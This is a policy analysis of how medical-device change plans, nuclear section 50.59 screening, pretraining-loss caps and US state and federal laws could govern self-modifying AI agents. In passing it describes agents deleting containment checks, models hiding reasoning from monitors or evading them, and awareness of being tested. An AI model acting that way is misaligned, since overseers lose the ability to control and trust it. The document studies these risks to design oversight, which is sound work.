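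Even a well-designed plan can leave out how changing one system affects another. CERRE imagines a hospital where system A estimates each patient's risk before surgery and system C uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The provider of A retrains it on newer patient data, as its plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But the hospital had validated C with the old estimates, so C may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed C.

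## Medical devices and nuclear plants: approving a range of changes in advance

American regulators have long dealt with products that change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges each medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, which doesn't suit software that learns from new patients. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power plants that run for decades, while their operators keep replacing equipment and revising procedures. Both agencies let companies make some changes without approval. Whether a change needs approval depends on how it affects safety or how well the product works, and even an improvement can need it.

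### The three parts of an FDA change plan

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If a company retrains its software and the new version finds more tumours, the company may have to submit another application before any patient benefits.

In 2019 the FDA proposed a way around this, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make any change that is consistent with the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

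- **Description of Modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- **Modification Protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance, and the developers must not use the test data for training. If a change fails its test because of something in the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.
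- **Impact Assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and what all of them together would do.

A plan may contain only changes meant to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and by law they cannot change its intended use. The FDA generally also wants the device's patients and conditions of use to stay the same, and it considers some changes unsuitable for any plan. It is willing to consider automatic software updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that the guidance is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning", or for new uses or unrestricted replacement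 of the model.

Under an FDA plan, specified improvements need no further approval. This is almost the reverse of the Beijing wording, under which improvements require approval.

### A patient monitor that learns to predict

One of the FDA's examples is a program for intensive care units. It reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the program detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

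The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original program detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points, so sensitivity must not fall below 87%. The retrained program detects 895 emergencies out of 1,000. Allowing for chance, the lower end of the estimate is:

0.895 − 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1000) ≈ 0.876

That is above 87%, so the manufacturer can release the update if false alarms have also fallen. If the test had included only 300 emergencies, the same detection rate would have put the lower end at about 86%, and the update would have failed. The manufacturer therefore has to prove that the new version is good enough, which is harder to do with a small test.

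The margin always starts from the original device, so 87% remains the minimum for every later update, and small losses can't add up to more than 3 points. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with the latest one, which would show a recent decline that was still within the margin.

In a second version of the example, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the program can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the manufacturer has to submit a new application, because the plan didn't mention prediction and contained no method for testing it. The FDA's example doesn't cover a manufacturer that notices the new ability and decides not to advertise it. This gap may be minor for a bedside monitor, but it would be serious for an agent that had learned to break into servers, since the agent could do so whatever its developer advertised.

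### Leaving the plan

If a manufacturer makes a change that isn't in its plan, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new application. A new application is also likely to be necessary if the change is in the plan but the manufacturer didn't follow the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company must apply again after retraining software that recommends ventilator settings. The retraining was in the plan, but the company had to use a different standard from the one in its protocol to decide which answers were correct.

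A company that releases such a change anyway is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can have the devices seized or ask a court to stop the sales. The company usually needs new authorization to change the plan, too. AI companies, by contrast, can change the limits in their safety policies themselves.

### How many manufacturers use the plans

Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, of which 43, or 5.4%, had a plan. Another study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right and covered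 the same devices, only 15 of the 626 devices authorized in 2023 and 2025 would have had plans.

It is unclear why few AI-enabled devices use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, and that they suspect unidentified barriers. Some companies may not know in advance what they will want to change, and others may rarely update their software. If the first problem is common, advance approval would be even harder for AI agents, whose developers have a much wider range of changes to foresee.

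Only 72% of the plans had public information on all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, how the company will notify users, and the impact assessment.

At least one company has used its plan for a substantial update. Fibresolve is software for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for both detecting the disease and ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

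### Eight questions for a nuclear operator

Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives nuclear operators a test to apply to each change they want to make, so they don't have to list future changes in advance. They compare the change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which they must keep up to date. The report describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents that could happen, and the calculations showing that the plant could withstand them.

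The current text of *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* in eCFR, an online edition of the regulations, defines a change as an addition, modification or removal that affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that it will work. Removing a safety device and rewriting a procedure therefore both count. The equivalents for an AI agent would be deleting a check from its scaffold and rewriting its prompt.

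The operator first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications in its licence, which always requires the NRC's approval. It then goes through eight criteria. It must get a licence amendment before making a change that would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report covers;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions;
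3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold back radioactive material;
8. depart from the methods of evaluation in the safety report.

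If none of these applies, the operator may go ahead without asking anyone.

Suppose an operator wants to replace two old cooling pumps, a main one and a backup, with more reliable models that share a digital controller. Each pump is less likely to fail than before, so the second criterion doesn't require approval. But a fault in the controller could now stop both pumps at once, which the safety report doesn't cover. The operator therefore needs approval under the sixth criterion, though a rule based only on reliability would have allowed the change without it.

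The eighth criterion prevents an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation method. It makes an exception if the new results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. A similar rule for AI would apply to the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the reviewer evolves along with the agent it reviews. The developer would need approval before the reviewer changed, even if the agent's scores stayed the same.

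When an operator makes a change without NRC approval, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why no approval was necessary. It must also send the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. The NRC can therefore review a decision years later and find out who made any mistake, and why.

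The weakest part of the test is the word "minimal". NRC (1999) introduced the principle of a minimal increase, but the regulation gives no number. It also treats changes that the operator has already made under the rule as part of the safety report, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as it now stands. If a 5% increase counted as minimal, ten such changes could make an accident 63% more frequent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without any approval. The limits in the seventh criterion don't shift with each change, and the NRC might notice the trend in the operator's summaries, but the text sets no limit on the total increase. The FDA handles this better because it compares changes with the original device.

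### The 2026 proposal to loosen the nuclear test

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a revision of its reactor rules, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), it would change section 50.59 to let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. Operators could also change some methods of analysis without approval if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring the uncertainty in them.

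The numerical estimates would include the frequency of damage to the reactor core, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. They would supplement the existing analysis. The other amendment would create a new exception to the eighth criterion. The NRC argues that operators now need a licence amendment merely to use a better simulation, and that the agency should review the process they use to establish a model's credibility instead of each model. This would bring the nuclear rule closer to the FDA's plans, in which the regulator also approves a process once and leaves the company to apply it.

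The proposal had not taken effect by late October 2026, so the eight criteria were still in force. The NRC took comments until 31 August, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in July that the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. On 22 October the NRC finalized a different rule, on the use of test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order that also led to the July proposal.

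### Applying both systems to the software agent

Other regulators have drawn on the FDA's approach. In 2023 the FDA published joint principles for such plans with its Canadian and British counterparts. The EU AI Act has an exception for predetermined changes but doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give, so *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* calls the FDA's plan the most developed outside reference for that exception.

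Applying this approach to an agent that changes itself is a bigger step, but several elements would still apply. The company that runs the software-repairing agent could write a baseline that lists the model version, the prompt, the tools, the accounts the agent can use, the work it is for, the test results and the failures the company has considered. An employee would then screen each change against the baseline and write down why it did or didn't need approval. The company would keep those records where an inspector could read them. It would also set a range of permitted changes, for example by allowing new prompts and monthly fine-tuning but no new accounts and no edits to the tests.

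The table applies both approaches to the eight test changes. It assumes that someone has approved such a baseline and that the agent normally works on a test copy of the company's software.

| Test change | A plan like the FDA's | A test like the NRC's |
|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model | Outside the plan | Needs approval, since the failures in the baseline were those of the old model |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Allowed if the plan specifies the data, rewards and pass marks | Needs approval if it makes a known failure noticeably more likely or could create a new one |
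| Fine-tuning on self-generated data | Same as for reinforcement learning | Same as for reinforcement learning |
| Scaffold rewrite | Allowed only if the plan describes the specific rewrite | Needs approval if it removes a check or affects the tests |
| New tool | A debugger could be in the plan; an account on a live server should not be | The debugger probably passes; the account makes a new type of accident possible |
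| Saved memory | Allowed if the plan limits what the agent may save | Passes if it doesn't affect how the agent does its work, which is hard to judge |
| Rewritten prompt | Allowed if it passes the tests in the plan | Counts as a changed procedure, so someone must screen it |
| More inference compute | Allowed up to a limit in the plan | Passes unless the company tested the agent only with a lower limit |

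Neither approach depends on where the change is stored. A debugger and access to a live server are both new tools, but either approach would treat them differently from each other.

A plan works well for routine retraining, where the developer knows what it will do and can set the pass marks, but a screening test works better for changes nobody planned, such as an agent's first request for a new tool. A company could use both, applying the test to any change the plan doesn't cover. The employee who applies the test should not rely on the agent's own account of its change, for the same reason that an agent shouldn't sort its own notes into facts and procedures.

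AI developers would have to report much more often than nuclear plants do. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, a developer could put out 3,504 versions in the 24 months between nuclear reports. There would also be too many saved notes to evaluate individually, so the company would have to exempt whole classes of them in advance.

### A stated purpose and known failures

The NRC had examined and licensed the plant, and the FDA had examined and authorized the device, before either company made changes on its own. An AI company could write its own baseline and approve it internally, but then every later version would be compared against a document that no outsider had checked.

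The baseline would also be harder to write. The patient monitor has one job, and the manufacturer can measure how often it misses an emergency or raises a false alarm. A general-purpose agent may repair software and answer a customer's letter on the same day, and a limit on changes to its intended use means little if that use is "whatever the customer asks for". In the FDA's skin-lesion example, the manufacturer needs a new application before it can offer software meant for doctors directly to patients. Users of a general-purpose agent change what it is used for by that much every day without telling the developer.

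The nuclear test depends just as much on known failures, because an evaluator can decide whether a change makes a new type of accident possible only by comparing that accident with the types already in the safety report. Engineers can trace how a pump failure would spread through a plant's pipes and valves, but nobody can trace a new reward's effects on an agent's behaviour in the same way, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. The test also needs an estimate of how often an accident would happen before and after a change, and an agent that has been in use for three months, in several versions, has hardly any record to base that estimate on.

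The comparison with medical devices is also weak because better performance usually makes a device safer. A monitor that detects more emergencies can't do much harm with that ability, but an agent that gets better at finding faults in software also gets better at finding the ones that would let an intruder in. The FDA's pass marks are mostly minimums, and an agent could meet them all by becoming more capable, so a plan for an agent would need maximums too. For example, permission to keep retraining could lapse once the agent solved more than a certain share of a set of hacking exercises, even if its repairs had also improved. The developer would have to choose the dangerous abilities in advance, so the maximums wouldn't cover an ability that nobody had thought of.

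One answer to these objections is to give the agent a narrower job. An agent that may only read a bank's documents and draft summaries for employees has a stated purpose, few tools and a manageable list of failures, such as leaving out a figure or revealing one customer's data to another. A plan like the FDA's seems practical for such a product. The case for one is less convincing for a company's internal research agent, which needs broad access to be useful and is meant to find changes nobody has thought of. Even the bank's agent contains a general-purpose model with abilities the job doesn't use, and its purpose stays narrow only as long as nobody, including the agent, gives it another tool.

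## Limits based on pretraining loss: OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

A plan like the FDA's works best for a product with a stated purpose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on what a model is used for, which is how well it predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to base shared safety standards on this measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later, on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and argued that a limit based on this measure alone would have serious drawbacks.

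### A loss computed by hand

In pretraining, a model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text, giving a probability to every possible token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring. For each position in a test text, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. This average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Suppose the text has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1:

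loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.1) / 4 ≈ 1.15

perplexity = e^1.15 ≈ 3.2

The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If it had given the last token a probability of 0.2, the loss would have been 0.98 and the perplexity 2.7. Lower loss and perplexity are better. The test text must not be in the model's training data.

Developers measure pretraining loss on the raw model, before reinforcement learning, so that later training can't change it, and neither can a tool or a scaffold. Letting the model reason step by step doesn't lower the loss either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In Raschka's summary, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply the knowledge. A limit on loss restricts only what the model gains from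 pretraining.

### Limits tied to monitoring

Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, lists the reasons for choosing loss. Loss measures broad ability in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. It may also indicate abilities that nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

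Under continual learning, a company could try to avoid approval by splitting one improvement into a hundred small ones. A fixed limit also prevents this, because the hundredth version has to meet the same limit as the first.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The statement gives no figure for that threshold and doesn't say who would approve crossing it, who would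 check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### How fast the loss is falling

OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its internal codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It is 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. The typical probability that a model gives to the right token has risen from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 48% for the unreleased model.

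Most of that change is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of OpenAI's 13 published figures, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost a year and a half, so the companies have much less time to agree on a limit than the older data suggested.

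The size of the acceleration is somewhat uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Recent models also train on more code, so a test made of code could overstate their improvement. But Ivanov's study of open-weight models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that using code, web pages or a mixture as the test text made little difference.

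### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's curve has a similar shape. Its loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025, then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. These numbers are far lower than OpenAI's, but Faisal (*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves are comparable because each company uses its own data and units.

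Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The problem with limits based on loss comes from what happens after pretraining. The table compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, using figures from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss, in each company's own units | Capability score |
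|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same pretraining loss but are 22 points apart, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

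OpenAI has a partial answer on GPT-4.5. A low loss indicates what a model could become, and GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3 if it had gone through the same reinforcement learning. Stopping GPT-4.5 first is therefore less perverse if the aim is to control base models. But this answer doesn't help with o3, which needed no better base model than GPT-4o's. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in its capabilities index nearly doubled starting in April 2024, and links the timing to the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly changing at that time.

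Ivanov has estimated how much a limit would leave untouched. The study took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their capability scores to a straight-line formula:

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The last term, c, is the improvement over time among models with the same loss. It was 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would continue under a fixed loss (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is rightly unsure that it would. The models in the sample came from companies that were free to improve pretraining, and a company without that option would put more money and people into everything else.

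### Making a model look worse

A cap on loss gives developers a reason to report a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but smaller distortions would be harder to see. If a model gives one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion, those tokens alone add 20.7 / 1,000, or about 0.02, to its loss, which is roughly equal to a year of OpenAI's progress before 2026.

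A developer could also raise the loss without obvious cheating. 机器之心 lists some methods Kaplan has in mind, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or training the model on a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it if the finished model works as well as before. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the worst abuses by reading the training code and data. They are less sure anyone could say what counts as gaming when a company has ordinary engineering reasons to change its training goal.

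### More reinforcement learning, or more hidden reasoning

Kaplan also objects on safety grounds that a company that can't improve pretraining may take a smaller model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for success. Heavy training can amplify a mistake in any of those rewards, much as Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls.

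As evidence, Anthropic released scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that had gone through the same later training. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This fits the idea that a better pretrained model learns good behaviour more readily. The evidence is thin because it covers only four models, all from one company, and because Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being tested, which could have improved its behaviour during the audit.

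Kaplan concedes that better pretraining carries its own risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things monitors read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too, and considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater risk. OpenAI's proposed milestone is about monitoring, so its case depends heavily on this point, which four audit scores aren't enough to settle.

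Companies could also spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train, as Anthropic warned and Lorica (2026) repeats in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If research continued at its 2026 pace during a one-year cap, a company could cut its loss by 0.156 in a single training run once the cap ended, or sooner if it broke the agreement. Anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They still favour the cap, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay is valuable even if faster progress follows.

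### The case for watching training

Any trigger tied to training is more practical than one tied to prompts or memory, because a developer can estimate before a run starts whether it will reach the trigger. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company used its internal codebase to predict the model's final loss on that code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. An approver could therefore decide before the new model existed, as the Beijing wording requires.

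Few organisations can carry out a very large training run, and they can't easily hide one. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts. Other governments can look for such a site through chip sales, power contracts and satellite pictures. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests how inspectors could check what happens inside it. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, the developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run to check the record.

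Nothing comparable exists for a prompt. The instructions GEPA produced for a two-stage search fit on a page, and anyone with access to a model can write a prompt that short. Two rival countries could agree to have humans approve every prompt, but neither could tell whether the other was complying. A narrow limit that both can check may slow development more than a broad one that neither trusts the other to keep. If Ivanov's estimate is roughly right, the narrow limit could cut the speed of development by nearly half.

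This argument supports limits on compute better than limits on loss. To check a loss, inspectors need the raw model, text it wasn't trained on, and proof that the developer hasn't handed over an older model. They also need a common unit, because loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000 characters, but one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, while both have a loss of 0.2 per character. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test without much difficulty, which seems right for companies willing to cooperate.

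Compute is easier to check than loss but is becoming a worse guide to ability. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, because training methods are improving quickly. Those improvements show up in a model's loss but not in its operation count. Lowering the threshold helps for a while, and Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 since June. A 90-day run of that size needs about 3,200 chips. A 10^24 run of the same length needs only 320, which a government would have much more trouble finding from outside.

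### Adding other measurements

Pachocki's limits would include measurements besides pretraining loss. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score taken after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work within each company, with access similar to an employee's.

Suppose a rule requires approval when a model's loss falls below 0.88 or its capability score passes 140. GPT-4.5 would need approval because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their scores, but GPT-4o would not. If the rule required both conditions, none of the four would need approval. The either-or rule therefore addresses the clearest fault in a loss limit, which is that it misses improvements from reinforcement learning. The table shows how the rule applies to the eight test changes if the evaluators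 use the strongest scaffold and tools available at the time.

| Test change | Loss limit alone | With Kaplan's added measurements |
|---|---|---|
| New pretrained model | Covered if its loss is below the limit | Covered, with further tests after training |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Not covered | Covered if the new score passes the limit |
| Fine-tuning on self-generated data | Not covered, unless it counts as more pretraining | Covered if the new score passes the limit |
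| Scaffold rewrite | Not covered | Covered only if someone repeats the tests |
| New tool | Not covered | Covered only if someone repeats the tests, which might also show that the tool helps the agent evade monitoring |
| Saved memory | Not covered | Missed, unless the tests use the agent's own memory |
| Rewritten prompt | Not covered | Missed until the next test |
| More inference compute | Not covered | Covered up to the budget used in the tests |

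The remaining gap is changes to a system after its last test, many of which happen once customers are using it. An estimate of how much AI is accelerating research could reveal the effect of these changes, whatever their source, but only after they had begun to speed up the research. Anthropic has also already found its own threshold of this kind hard to apply.

A company could also manipulate a capability score by testing the model with a small token budget or a weak scaffold. Kaplan argues that a company could lower the score only by harming its own product or by lying, but this method requires neither. In Starace's experiment, the choice of scaffold changed one Claude model's score by as much as 28 percentage points. Anthropic's own comparison has a milder version of this problem, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.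 Evaluators inside the company could prevent such manipulation if they chose the test settings themselves.

A developer can also forecast loss before a run, but gets the final capability score only once the model exists. Kaplan's answer draws on Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's idea that a company should wait some days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The wait gives evaluators time to test the model before it helps build its successor. But the wait only restricts the model's use, while the Beijing wording requires approval to create it.

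Each added measurement also makes a training limit harder for countries to verify. A government can estimate another country's chips and electricity from outside, but to check a capability score it would need its own evaluators inside the other country's laboratories, working with the most valuable models there.

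## American laws and proposals on self-improving AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses training compute to determine when it applies. The bill was narrower until July 2025, when amendments announced in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* turned it into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. It makes developers decide which changes are large enough to tell the public about, but doesn't require anyone to approve those changes.

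### How SB 53 counts later training

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. If P is the compute for the original run and M₁, M₂ and so on are the later rounds, the Act covers the model when:

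P + M₁ + M₂ + … > 10^26

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then runs two rounds of reinforcement learning with 2 × 10^25 operations each. The total is 9 × 10^25 after the first round and 1.1 × 10^26 after the second, so the model becomes a frontier model although neither round was large. California clearly requires the developer to add the rounds together, but it is unclear whether the European Commission's one-third test does.

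SB 53 is more lenient towards customers. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A bank that fine-tunes another company's model with 10^24 operations therefore has no duties under the Act, however much compute the original developer used.

Of the eight test changes, only a new pretrained model, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on self-generated data add to the total. By Faisal's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the threshold anyway.

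### What a substantially modified model must disclose

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

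The Act has no numerical test for a substantial modification. Each of these larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The company must then follow its framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company that adopted Anthropic's old fourfold trigger would be bound by it, but a company could also write a much vaguer test, which would be harder to enforce.

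*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends this division of labour because the companies have most of the technical expertise and government bodies can check their claims. The report treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question for California. That level of detail largely determines how the frameworks apply to modifications.

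The Act's reporting duty applies when a developer deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to others. The developer does not have to publish a report on an agent that improves itself inside the laboratory. However, the larger developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office may therefore learn of such an agent, but only after it has started work.

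New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a compute cost above $100 million. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million, which California's compute total may miss. It would also have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's law had lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The signed act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours,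 compared with 15 days in California. Ziosi and colleagues note that Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

### A federal ban that an agency could lift

In late September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, gave CNBC a summary of a bill called the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) explains in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, as well as models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Each ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

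This is the American proposal closest to the Beijing wording, since it would prohibit the activity unless a public body approves it first. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to it directly. Employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

The summary doesn't define recursive self-improvement, so the scope of the main ban is unknown. The ban on changing controls is easier to apply and probably more useful, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent got better. If the software-repairing agent rewrites its scaffold and deletes the line that stops it from opening a network connection, it has changed its containment. Few of the rules in earlier sections would explicitly cover that change. A rewritten prompt could also count if it changed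 the agent's core objectives, but an instruction to reproduce faults before repairing them would not.

Khanna's agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, not on Cursor or the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### California's proposed power to cap

On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations, ordered by Newsom in September, for mandatory standards and oversight. According to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026), they would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, described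 as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input.

People who welcomed the recommendations disagreed about what this power is. The governor's office called it a power to cap, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called it a ban. Both may be right, since a cap of zero would be a ban, but a company planning next year's research would want to know which to expect.

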